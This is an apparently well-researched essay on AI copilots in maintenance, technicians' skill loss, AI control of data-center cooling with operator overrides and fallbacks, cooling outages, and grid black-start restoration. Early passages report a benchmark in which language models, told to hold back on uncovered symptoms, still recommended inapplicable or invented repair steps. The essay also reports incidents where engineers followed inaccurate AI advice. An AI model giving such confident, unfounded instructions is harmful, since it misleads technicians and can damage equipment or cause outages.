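*Plant Memory* (2026), a proposal for organizing maintenance records, finds that past work orders typically list the parts used and their cost, but rarely why the machine failed. Any explanation may be a few abbreviated words in a mixture of English and Hindi. An assistant can misread the abbreviations and give a confident answer that the reader can't check. A similar problem occurs when the right manual is missing and the search returns one for a slightly different model.

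Even when a manual is available, it may not cover the fault. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *DiagFlowBench*, turned 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a manufacturer into 1,676 simulated conversations and tested ten language models on them. When the technician's report matched the flowchart, the models chose the right next step 70% to 85% of the time. In half of the conversations, the technician also said something the flowchart didn't cover, such as a symptom that had no branch. The models had instructions to hold back in these cases, but they recommended a real step that didn't apply 16% to 67% of the time and invented a step 2% to 9% of the time.

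Companies often connect copilots to official procedures to stop them from making things up, and this worked. Steps that are in the manual but wrong for the situation are harder to catch, because software that checks whether a step exists will accept them. The models tested were mostly small or older, and the best models in late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a technician can only catch the remaining ones by knowing the machine well enough to see that the step doesn't fit.

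### Evidence on speed and repair quality

The best field evidence comes from Google's data centers. Wen and colleagues randomly assigned machines to their neural network, HardwareDx, or to the older hand-written rules. The trial covered 225 repair periods on machines with Nvidia H100 chips and 2,567 on TPU machines. HardwareDx cut GPU downtime by an estimated 18.3%, with a standard error of 7.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 3% and 33%. The plausible range for TPUs is narrower, roughly 11% to 21%. Technicians in both groups followed instructions from software, so the trial can't show how HardwareDx compares with a technician working unaided.

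The trial also shows how quickly software can take over diagnosis from people. The share of H100 cases that the software could diagnose rose from 83% to 94%, leaving people about 6% instead of 17%. Yet the network learned partly from experts who reviewed old repairs and worked out which part had actually been at fault. Wen and colleagues hope to rely less on these experts by training on repair outcomes.

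For copilots that answer technicians' questions, most of the published numbers come from companies that sell or promote the tools:

- 24x7 Magazine's *AI Enabling 39% Faster Repairs, Field Service Report Shows* covers an industry report on nearly 160 service organizations, which also credits AI with a 21% increase in repair accuracy. Organizations that adopt AI early may simply be better run.
- McKinsey's *Rewiring maintenance with gen AI* says a copilot cut unscheduled downtime by "as much as 90 percent" at a factory where operators had relied on trial and error. That is a best case.
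- BCG reports that smart glasses made experienced rail technicians 20% more efficient and newer ones nearly 30%. The glasses also connected them to human experts by video, so AI may deserve little of the credit.
- C3 AI's *Generative AI for Maintenance* claims a cut of over 90% in the time needed to find information, based on 17 users and about 300 questions in the first week.
- MaintainX says one customer, Autowash, cut its average repair time by 74%.

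Copilots probably do save time, because searching long manuals is slow. These figures don't establish how much, and they are almost no evidence of whether repairs last longer. Academic studies often measure only the software's accuracy. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) gives its gas turbine system a score of 88.5% on a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms, but that doesn't show that the turbines ran any better afterwards. In a related field, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested 48 experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and found that AI advice with explanations improved their visual inspection, which is an easier task than working out why a machine has stopped.

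### What people learn while AI helps them

Help with a task can make people better at it while they have the help and worse once it is gone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial on mathematics lessons, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly, then scored 17% worse on a test without it than students who had practised alone. It also reports that students with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than students without AI.

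Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. A technician who made the same mistake wouldn't see a reason to practise.

School mathematics is very different from pump repair. A technician who misdiagnoses a pump finds out when it trips again, which is feedback that practice problems may not provide. But a technician whose copilot is usually right will rarely get that feedback, and when the copilot is wrong, she may learn only that it made a mistake.

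Programming is closer to repair work, because programmers also look for faults in systems they can't see all at once. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls the participants mostly junior, but a table in the paper shows that more than half had coded for at least seven years, so the effect isn't limited to beginners. Anthropic also sells a coding assistant, so it is unlikely to have been looking for this result.

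The largest gap was on debugging questions. Four participants repeatedly asked the AI to find or check their errors, much as a technician might use a copilot. They averaged 24% on the quiz and were the slowest, at 31 minutes. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the researchers sorted people into them afterwards, so the more able participants may have asked better questions.

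The quiz also came minutes after the task. Nobody had to touch a machine, so the result applies more to how technicians diagnose faults than to how they work with tools. Using AI could also reduce persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After using AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Giving up early would be a serious weakness in a technician looking for a fault that appears once a week.

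Companies can't tell from how often their staff use AI whether those staff could now do the same work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that usage records show only the work people did with AI.

### Technicians who trained with a computer coach

The best experiments on actual technicians used Sherlock, a computer tutor the Air Force developed in the 1980s. Sherlock simulated the test equipment in an F-15 repair shop and gave trainees progressively harder faults to find. Trainees who got stuck could ask for up to five levels of hints, from a recap of their work so far to detailed instructions for the next step.

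In the first trial, which Parker describes, researchers paired 32 technicians by ability and gave one in each pair about 20 hours with Sherlock over three weeks. The others continued their usual on-the-job training. Afterwards, the tutored group scored about 20 points higher on a troubleshooting test, close to the scores of technicians with nearly ten years' experience. Five to six months later, they were still about 15 points ahead.

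Gott reports a second trial with an improved version at three air bases. The tutored technicians and those who kept to on-the-job training had worked for an average of 33 months, compared with more than ten years for the master technicians. The researchers also tested them on equipment that none of them had seen before:

| Group | Technicians | Score on equipment from the tutor | Score on unfamiliar equipment |
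|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-job training only | 23 | 59 | 55 |
| Sherlock | 18 | 95 | 82 |
| Master technicians | 13 | 85 | 91 |

The tutored group beat the masters on the equipment used in Sherlock, but Sherlock had trained them on exactly that kind of problem. Unfamiliar equipment was a fairer test, and on it they did worse than the masters but far better than their peers. They also swapped far fewer parts without good reason, something Gott says technicians do when they have run out of ideas. They were no better at avoiding unsafe actions.

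These results apply to physical repair better than the classroom and programming studies do, but they have limits. In the tests, technicians mostly talked through faults, and the Air Force was assessing its own product. Sherlock could also let trainees struggle because the simulated aircraft had no repair deadline, unlike the equipment a technician fixes with an AI assistant on the job.

### When a copilot teaches

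Supporters of copilots can point out that experienced mechanics are retiring with or without them, and that much of what those mechanics know will be lost unless it is recorded. *SuSi-RAG* (2026), a system for searching maintenance documents, relies on procedures that senior engineers have annotated with their own insights for junior colleagues to use. The *Plant Memory* proposal would also find gaps in the records and ask technicians to fill them in. Its AI tools can propose a new fact, but a person has to verify it. If somebody had asked the contractor what "pump overhauled" meant, the next technician might have found the large impeller in minutes.

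Without a copilot, a novice alone on a night shift may have to guess. Novices also seem to gain the most from AI help. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI helped call center workers resolve 15% more problems on average, and the least experienced workers benefited most. If beginners are useful sooner, employers have more reason to hire them, which could slow the decline in apprenticeships that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But employers could also keep them at beginner level, because someone who can follow instructions costs less than an expert.

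Whether the novice becomes an expert depends partly on what the copilot replaces. Bastani's hints replaced practice that students could have done on their own, and at best left them no better off. Sherlock added practice that trainees weren't getting. Parker explains that senior technicians took the hard faults because the shop's first job was to keep planes flying and beginners might break expensive equipment. A copilot could also add practice by letting an apprentice attempt a difficult repair under supervision, but it would reduce practice if it left the apprentice only part swaps.

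Small software changes might also help. A copilot could ask for the technician's diagnosis before showing one, and give a hint before a full answer unless the delay would be dangerous or costly. It could also explain its reasoning with examples from the same machine. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) found that novice programmers who learned debugging from examples specific to their code were still as fast and accurate three weeks later, while those without instruction got slower.

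Parker worried that step-by-step job aids and self-diagnosing machines gave technicians "a false sense of security". A company could check for this by testing its staff without the copilot. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested medical trainees on cancer diagnosis. One group had AI help on their first 15 cases and none on the next 15. Other groups had it only during training, or not at all. A pump manufacturer could run the same experiment with a simulator and a few dozen apprentices.

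## AI control of data center cooling and operations

Technicians make the decisions when they use maintenance copilots, but in some data centers AI adjusts the cooling plant itself while staff supervise. When cooling fails in a hall full of AI accelerators, people have very little time to take over, so the outcome depends heavily on what designers and operators prepared beforehand.

### From the chip to the outside air

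In a liquid-cooled server, water flows through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip. The warmed water goes to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to a second loop of water that serves the whole building. In hot weather a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a third loop. That loop runs to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the air. In cold weather the plant can often bypass the chiller. Air-cooled servers differ mainly at the start, where fans blow air over the chips and then past coils of chilled water.

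Operators can change the temperature of the water leaving the chillers, the speed of the pumps and fans, the number of machines running and the position of the valves. These settings affect one another. Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chiller, for example, but the fans and pumps must move more air and water to remove the same heat.

The best setting is often counterintuitive. A pump's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two pumps at half speed can move as much water as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25). The actual saving is usually smaller, because some of the pressure a pump has to overcome doesn't fall with speed. Still, an operator may waste electricity by switching off every pump the plant can spare.

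### How Google moved from advice to control

In 2016 Google's AI lab, DeepMind, described software that recommended cooling settings to the company's data center staff. DeepMind had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid recommending settings that would exceed the plant's limits.

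The researchers tested the software on a working data center by turning its recommendations on and off. They reported that the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced overhead (all the energy that doesn't go to the computers) by 15%. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and the total electricity bill by about 1.6%, which is still a lot of money at Google's scale.

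The operators learned from the software, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines. They also found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether it could make the changes itself. In August 2018 Google let it control the cooling directly at several data centers, which DeepMind called a first at that scale, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

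Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The software, which runs in the cloud, collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that it has low confidence in, and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators have defined.
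4. It picks the action that should use the least energy and sends it to the data center.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI breaks a safety limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can override any action or leave AI mode at any time. When they leave AI mode, control passes to conventional software with hand-written rules rather than to people, as also happens when Google's HardwareDx repair system goes down. Running the pumps by hand is a further step that needs separate practice.

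Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The 30% figure isn't comparable with the 40% from 2016. It measures the drop in energy used per unit of cooling from the plant's record before AI control, while the 2016 test compared periods with and without recommendations. A comparison with past records can also reflect changes in weather, computing load or equipment. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, which probably reduced the savings.

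Direct control also changed how operators learned from the software. When they carried out each recommendation themselves, they had a reason to ask why the software made it. They still learned from the new system, and one operator was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to make colder water. But they were now learning by watching, which Bainbridge thought was a poor way to keep a skill.

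### What other operators allow

AI cooling control has spread beyond Google. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells it to other companies. Meta's engineers have described a similar system that they trained in a simulator. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that major cooling suppliers are also building machine learning into their management software. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their owners, also found that few organizations have experience with AI designed for data centers, and those with experience tend to keep their results private.

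The survey asked operators which decisions they would let an adequately trained AI system make:

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings within fixed ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
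| None of these | 6% | 9% |

So fewer than a third would allow what Google has done since 2018. The operators were asked what they would permit, not what they use, and most of them don't run AI data centers. Only 24% had any racks (cabinets of servers) that draw 30 kilowatts or more, whereas a rack of recent AI accelerators can draw over 100. The few companies that run the largest AI sites may be much more willing.

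Operators would be most willing to let AI analyze alarms, but they would then lose practice in diagnosing problems. Weinschenk (2026), in *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, says there is little direct research on skill loss in data centers, so she relies partly on interviews and evidence from other industries. Managers told her about staff who were so intent on scanning QR codes during their rounds that they walked past visible fuel and coolant leaks. This example doesn't involve AI, but it suggests that people can lose the habit of looking at equipment even when they are standing next to it.

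Weinschenk also worries that newcomers may never develop a wider understanding of the site, because some companies use AI to train them quickly for a few tasks and leave the hard problems to a small group of experts. This approach is understandably tempting, since 53% of operators in the 2026 survey had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier.

### Automatic recovery and robots

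Software can also resume a job after a chip fails without immediate human help. NVIDIA's *Which GPU systems detect a failing accelerator and resume the job* (2026) describes the company's Mission Control software, which runs health checks, isolates a faulty machine and restarts the job on the others from a saved copy of its progress. This is a sales page and gives no success rate, but the approach resembles what Meta's engineers have reported from their training runs. Faulty machines still accumulate until a technician replaces the parts, but this doesn't have to happen overnight.

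Robots can replace parts, but they have mostly handled simple ones. The Chinese technology company Alibaba said in the late 2010s that its robot could find and replace a failed hard drive in about four minutes. Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that handle the plug-in modules at the ends of fiber-optic cables. Drives and modules are easier for robots to replace because they slide out from the front of a machine, while many other parts in a GPU machine are inside the case, behind cables.

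Some new AI racks hold servers in trays that connect to power and cooling water as they slide in, so a robot could swap a whole tray without reaching the parts inside and leave a person to open it at a bench. Technicians would lose little skill if they still diagnosed and repaired the servers. If the operator sent broken trays back to the manufacturer instead, the site would lose that skill, as some fabs seem to be losing theirs.

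### Seventy seconds

The time available after a cooling failure depends on how much water there is to absorb the heat. Take a rack that draws 120 kilowatts and has 100 liters of water in its own loop. Suppose the building's water stops flowing while the rack's pump keeps running. The time for the water to warm by Δ*T* degrees is

*t* = *mc*Δ*T* / *P*

where *m* is the mass of the water, *c* is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree and *P* is the power. For a rise of 20 °C, that gives 100 × 4,186 × 20 / 120,000, or about 70 seconds.

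If the rack's own pump stops, the chips have even less time, because only the water already in the cold plates absorbs their heat. A tenth of a liter on a 1,000-watt chip would warm by 20 °C in about eight seconds. Chips normally slow down and then switch themselves off before they burn out, so a pump failure would probably lose work but not destroy the chips.

Nobody can diagnose a fault and walk to a pump room in 70 seconds. Google's AI wouldn't help much either, because it takes a snapshot only every five minutes. The first response has to come from automatic equipment, such as pumps on battery power and a standby pump that starts when the pressure drops. Designers can also add a tank of cold water. Giving a 10-megawatt hall another 15 minutes with the same 20 °C rise would take about 108,000 liters, which would fill a tank five meters wide and 5.5 meters tall. Fifteen minutes is enough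 for a technician to start a pump by hand if she has practised, but probably not if she first has to find the right pump.

Older halls give people more time to respond because they use less power and have more air, metal and water per kilowatt to absorb heat. People may have hours to act in one building and seconds in another, so a technician used to the first could misjudge how long she has in the second.

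### Outages that tested the fallback

Recovery from an outage in the Netherlands in July 2026 depended on switching pumps by hand. According to Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026), a voltage dip of three milliseconds hit a data center that a provider runs for Google. The chillers' controller went offline and didn't signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had electricity, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had disabled the backup cooling.

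The hall reached 44 °C after about two hours. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps from "auto" to "hand", and cooling fully recovered four hours and 41 minutes after the dip. Flipping the switches can't have taken long, so staff presumably spent most of that time working out what was wrong and getting to the equipment. It was also the middle of the night there. Google doesn't mention AI in the controls, and a simple controller was enough to cause the problem. Google's planned fixes include a review of the pump controls and, for one of the affected services, monthly emergency drills with the data center team.

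Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US research center, had a similar failure in 2025. A fault in a backup power unit stopped all the lab's chillers and water pumps, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat, according to a presentation by Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025). This is the simplest manual fallback, and it requires no knowledge of chillers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to move traffic elsewhere in May 2026 when a cooling failure in Northern Virginia cut power to some of its servers. The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades* describes AWS "scrambling" to bring extra cooling capacity online.

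Staff can switch a pump by hand only if they can get to it. On October 4, 2021, a Facebook engineer ran a maintenance command that accidentally disconnected all the company's data centers from one another. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Engineers couldn't log in remotely, and the failure also broke many of the internal tools they would normally have used to investigate.

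Facebook sent people to the data centers, where its own security measures slowed them down. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had designed the routers to be hard to modify even for someone standing in front of them. Office workers also reported that their badges no longer opened doors. Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region, but had never rehearsed losing the network that connects its regions. The rehearsals still helped its engineers bring services back gradually, to avoid a sudden jump in power use that could have damaged electrical equipment. For a plant that takes instructions from AI in the cloud, the equivalent preparation would be to make sure staff can open the doors, read the manuals and start the pumps when the network is down.

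AWS had a software version of this problem in October 2025. An internet address record was empty and the automatic repair failed, so someone had to fix it by hand, according to BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete*. Weinschenk describes two incidents from March 2026 that did involve AI. An Amazon engineer caused an outage by following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated source. A Meta engineer who trusted an AI's answer exposed internal data to unauthorized colleagues for about two hours. Both were software mistakes unrelated to cooling, but they involved the same habit of accepting an answer without checking it.

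### Do people cause most outages?

One argument for handing more of the work to machines is that people cause most outages, so automation should make data centers safer. An often-cited example is the ten-hour outage in Illinois that stopped trading at the exchange operator CME in November 2025. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), on-site staff and contractors failed to follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system overloaded as a result.

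Human error is often said to account for two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages, a figure that comes from Uptime. The headline of ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* presents it that way, but the article says more accurately that people played "a direct or indirect role". In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) treat human error as a contributing factor and generally not as a root cause. If a generator fails to start because somebody serviced it badly, they would usually count the outage as a power failure, with human error as a contributing factor.

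In Uptime's early 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to their significant outages, and about 31% called it a major contributor. The most common problem was staff not following procedures, which 59% mentioned. In a separate question, 56% of operators named power as the primary cause of their latest serious outage.

Automation can't remove all human error if the term includes mistakes people make in designing and programming the automation. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centers, and services failed for about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the automatic control logic had a "misconfiguration" and didn't check both the voltage and the position of a breaker. Someone had made that mistake long before the cable failed,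 so staff on shift couldn't have avoided it by being more careful.

The statistic also leaves out the outages that people prevented. A mechanic who replaces a bad bearing before it fails, for example, doesn't appear in an outage survey. To find out whether AI control is safer, operators would have to compare similar sites with and without it, counting both the failures it causes and those it prevents. Google could probably do this with its own records, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

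Human error is still a serious problem, and it makes manual practice harder to arrange. A technician who takes a working plant off automatic control to practise could cause an outage. Weinschenk recommends regular manual drills for staff at every level. Operators can reduce the risk by practising on a standby pump in cool weather, or by running the whole plant by hand before the servers are installed. Running the whole plant by hand gives the most realistic practice, but it can be done only once, and the people who do it may have left by the time the controller fails.

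## Restarting a power grid after a blackout

During a blackout, a data center can run on its own generators until the fuel runs out. After that it needs the grid, but most power stations also need the grid to start, because a large plant has to run its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any electricity. Operators therefore rebuild the grid from a few generators that can start without outside power, a process called black start. They almost never have to do this for real, so they learn it mostly from drills.

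### From one generator to a working grid

PJM runs the grid for 13 states in the eastern US and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its Manual 36 (PJM, 2026) sets out its restoration plan.

Operators first find out what still works. A collapsing grid sets off a huge number of alarms, and control-room screens may show the wrong switch positions. PJM therefore relies on people in the substations to read meters and check breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines.

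Next, staff start the black start units. These are often hydroelectric stations, which need little power to open their gates, or gas turbines with a battery or diesel engine to get them turning. The first unit sends power along a "cranking path", a set of lines chosen to carry it to a larger plant. Plants that are still hot and can restart within four hours get priority. PJM also aims to get outside power to nuclear sites within four hours to keep them safely shut down, but the reactors restart too late to help in the early stages of the restart.

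The path has to avoid unnecessary lines, because a long, lightly loaded line raises the voltage. This effect is about 17 times as strong per mile on a 500-kilovolt line as on a 138-kilovolt line. Where no detailed study exists, PJM asks for at least 20 MW of load and 30 MW of generating capacity for every mile of 500-kilovolt line. A 50-mile line would need 1,000 MW of load and 1,500 MW of generating capacity, so operators usually have to restore the lower-voltage network first.

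### Why operators add customers in small blocks

All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, and in North America they produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). When customers draw more power than the generators produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A device called a governor senses this and opens a valve to feed the turbine more steam, water or fuel.

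Droop describes how strongly a governor reacts. It is the fall in frequency, as a percentage of normal, that would take a generator from no output to full output. With 5% droop on a 60 Hz system, that fall is 3 Hz. If a group of generators picks up extra load, the frequency settles lower by

Δ*f* = droop × 60 Hz × (added load ÷ generating capacity)

Suppose an "island", a restored area cut off from the rest of the grid, has 200 MW of generation and the operator reconnects a neighborhood that draws 10 MW. The frequency dips for a few seconds because the turbines take time to respond, then partly recovers and settles at 59.85 Hz, which is 0.05 × 60 × 10/200 = 0.15 Hz below normal. The operator then raises the generators' output to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz and can reconnect another block. On a grid with 100,000 MW of generation, the same neighborhood would lower the frequency by only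 0.0003 Hz.

PJM gives rules of thumb for the largest block each type of generator can take, as a share of its rating. This is what they would mean for 200 MW of each type, assuming 5% droop and a starting frequency of 60 Hz:

| Generator | Largest block | Block on 200 MW | Frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam plant burning fossil fuel | 5% | 10 MW | 59.85 Hz |
| Hydroelectric | 15% | 30 MW | 59.55 Hz |
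| Gas (combustion) turbine | 25% | 50 MW | 59.25 Hz |

The 5% for steam plants is a separate figure from the 5% droop. Steam plants have the lowest limit because their boilers can't make more steam within a few seconds, while a gas turbine can quickly burn more fuel.

Only the steam plant's block keeps the frequency within the 59.75 to 61.0 Hz that PJM wants during restoration. The percentages are the most that generators can withstand, and an operator who added the full 50 MW to the gas turbines would have to call on reserves or cut some customers off again. Operators therefore need to use smaller blocks, and PJM tells them to raise the frequency slightly above 60 Hz before each one.

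Operators also have to estimate how much power each block of customers will draw when reconnected. After hours without power, refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all start at once, so a neighborhood that normally draws 10 MW may draw far more for a while.

The same percentages limit how hard operators can run any one generator, because if it fails, the others must suddenly pick up its load. In one of PJM's examples, an 800 MW island has 300 MW of steam plants, 400 MW of gas turbines and 100 MW of hydro. Its generators could absorb a sudden loss of 15 + 100 + 15 = 130 MW, so the island could collapse if a generator carrying 200 MW failed. Relays that automatically disconnect some customers can raise the limit.

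### Joining the islands

Several islands usually grow at the same time, each with a slightly different frequency. To join two of them, operators adjust the smaller one until its frequency and voltage match the larger one's. An operator then watches a synchroscope, a dial that shows how far the two are out of step, and closes the breaker between them when the needle is moving slowly and the two are aligned. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage equipment and shut down one or both islands. PJM forbids any attempt without a synchroscope or a relay that checks the alignment.

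Each time operators join two restarted parts of the grid, the frequency becomes steadier and they can reconnect customers in larger blocks. Before the parts are joined, operators work without much of their usual software. PJM's operators may have to tell each company by voice how much to raise or lower its generation, in whole numbers. They also estimate power flows themselves, because PJM's program for predicting which lines would overload after a failure is of little use until most of the network is back.

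### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, leaving nearly 60 million people without power. It was the worst blackout in Europe in over 20 years. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse to poor control of rising voltage, which made generators disconnect one after another.

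These are the main steps in the recovery, in local time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | A first line from France is live |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is live |
| By 13:30 | Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black start |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | The first Portuguese black start plant is running |
| 17:26 | The second Portuguese plant is running |
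| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

The two Portuguese start times and the times for the links and the hydroelectric stations come from an encyclopedia article, *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. The other times come from the ENTSO-E investigators' factual report, as summarized by Power Peak Digest. Some customers got power back only after the transmission grid was restored. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00 the next morning.

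Spain restored its grid with power from neighboring countries and from its own plants at the same time. In *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) credit the recovery to gas and hydroelectric plants and the connections to other countries. Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power, so it could not import electricity at first and took more than three and a half hours to get its first plant running.

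The investigators also found that early black start attempts failed and that certain lines repeatedly tripped (disconnected automatically). Operators therefore had to change the plan as they went, in a situation none of them had faced on this scale. A year later, Red Eléctrica (2026) released a documentary in which its staff reconstruct the day. Accounts like these could help pass on what the staff learned if trainers use them to design harder drills.

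Manual control worked less well before the collapse. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the final report found that manual operations at conventional power plants delayed their response to the rising voltage. Automatic equipment is better for a fault that develops in seconds. Recovery took about 12 hours in Portugal and 15 and a half in Spain, which gave people time to think.

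According to Digital Substation, the final report also recommends black start tests every three years and after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. Retesting makes sense because a new setting can stop a plant from starting the way it did in its last test.

### Ukraine in December 2015

After a cyberattack on Ukraine on December 23, 2015, crews had to restore power without working control software. Hackers took over the control systems of three regional power distribution companies, opened breakers at about 30 substations from the operators' own screens, and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely.

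Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, although the companies had to run with less automation for months afterwards.

This recovery was much easier than a black start. The national grid stayed live, so the crews only had to reconnect customers to it. They had only about 30 substations to visit, the breakers had local controls, and the crews knew how to use them. A country that lost remote control of thousands of substations at once would need far more people, and line crews are already scarce. Even in this attack, a utility that had removed the local controls or stopped training people to use them would have taken much longer to recover.

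### AI in the control room

Grid operators have used forms of AI for decades, for example to forecast demand. Language models are newer to the control room, and their most developed use is sorting alarms. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes eGridGPT, an assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory in Colorado. It is meant to help when 1,000 alarms arrive an hour.

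Its alarm tool, SEA-IT, works roughly like this:

1. It adds a location, a priority and a time for action to the alarms.
2. The operator asks what is going on, and a language model looks up the relevant alarms and operating instructions.
3. The software can run simulations on a "digital twin", a computer model of the grid kept in line with live measurements.
4. It suggests actions that the operator can accept or refuse with a yes or a no.

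In Kroposki's example, the lines at many substations appear to be down, but no measurements are coming in, so the tool suggests restarting the data link. Later it suggests changing the generators' output because the frequency is falling.

Wrong advice to restart a data link does little harm, but wrong advice to change the generators' output is riskier, and an operator who has not worked out the situation independently has little basis for rejecting it. Kroposki relies on psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experienced people decide quickly by recognizing that a situation resembles one they have seen before. If software always finds the similar case, new operators will have less practice at recognizing one themselves. Operators could follow Bainbridge's suggestion of regular manual control by sorting some of the alarms unaided on quiet days.

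Missing measurements are also harder to interpret in a real blackout, because the substation itself may have no power. Restarting the link wouldn't help in that case, and PJM sends someone to the substation to find out.

Operators make the decisions today, and the laboratory presents eGridGPT as a tool to support them. But it also lists more automation, "especially in emergency condition", among the functions of future control rooms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) gives several reasons why this automation could come slowly. Utilities keep their grid data confidential, so there is little to train AI on, and AI may meet extreme cases unlike anything in its training. It is also unclear how AI would fit into rules that require human operators to be certified. Neither presentation gives an error rate for the tool or compares operators who use it with operators who don't, so there is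 no evidence yet that it improves their decisions.

Automated switching is more established on local networks. Many utilities have software that locates a fault, isolates the damaged section and feeds the other customers from a neighboring line, sometimes without an operator's approval. This works because the neighboring line is live. In a black start there may be no live line nearby, and every new connection changes the frequency and voltage of the small island of grid that is already running.

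AI could be most useful in a black start when planned paths fail, as some did in Spain and Portugal. PJM expects its operators to use "professional judgment" when conditions don't match the plan. The laboratory wants eGridGPT to run 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, which might let operators compare many alternative paths while a crew drives to a substation. The simulations would depend on accurate information about which equipment still worked, much of which would come from the crews.

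### What the rules require people to practise

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the US grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Two of these standards, EOP-005 and EOP-006, cover restoration. Their main requirements for skills and testing are:

- Regional coordinators such as PJM must hold two restoration drills a year.
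- Control-room operators must have restoration training every year.
- Field staff whose restoration tasks differ from their normal work must have at least two hours of training every two years.
- Utilities must see that each black start generator is tested at least once every three years, to show that it can start without outside power.

The training requirement for field staff looks the weakest. Accuracy fades within months without practice, so two hours every two years probably isn't enough to keep someone accurate at an unusual switching job, though staff who switch breakers every week will forget less.

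PJM does more than the minimum in some respects. It tests black start generators every year, and it holds a region-wide drill each spring and drills for individual transmission companies each fall. An operator who attends both practises about every six months.

The drills in fall 2025 had 224 participants. According to PJM's *2025 Fall Restoration Drills* (2026), communication was good and companies carried out their plans well. Some companies realized that their plans needed more detail, and many newer operators learned how to balance generation with load. Balancing is the basic task of running an island, but PJM normally does it for the whole region, so operators at the transmission companies can go a whole career without doing it outside a drill.

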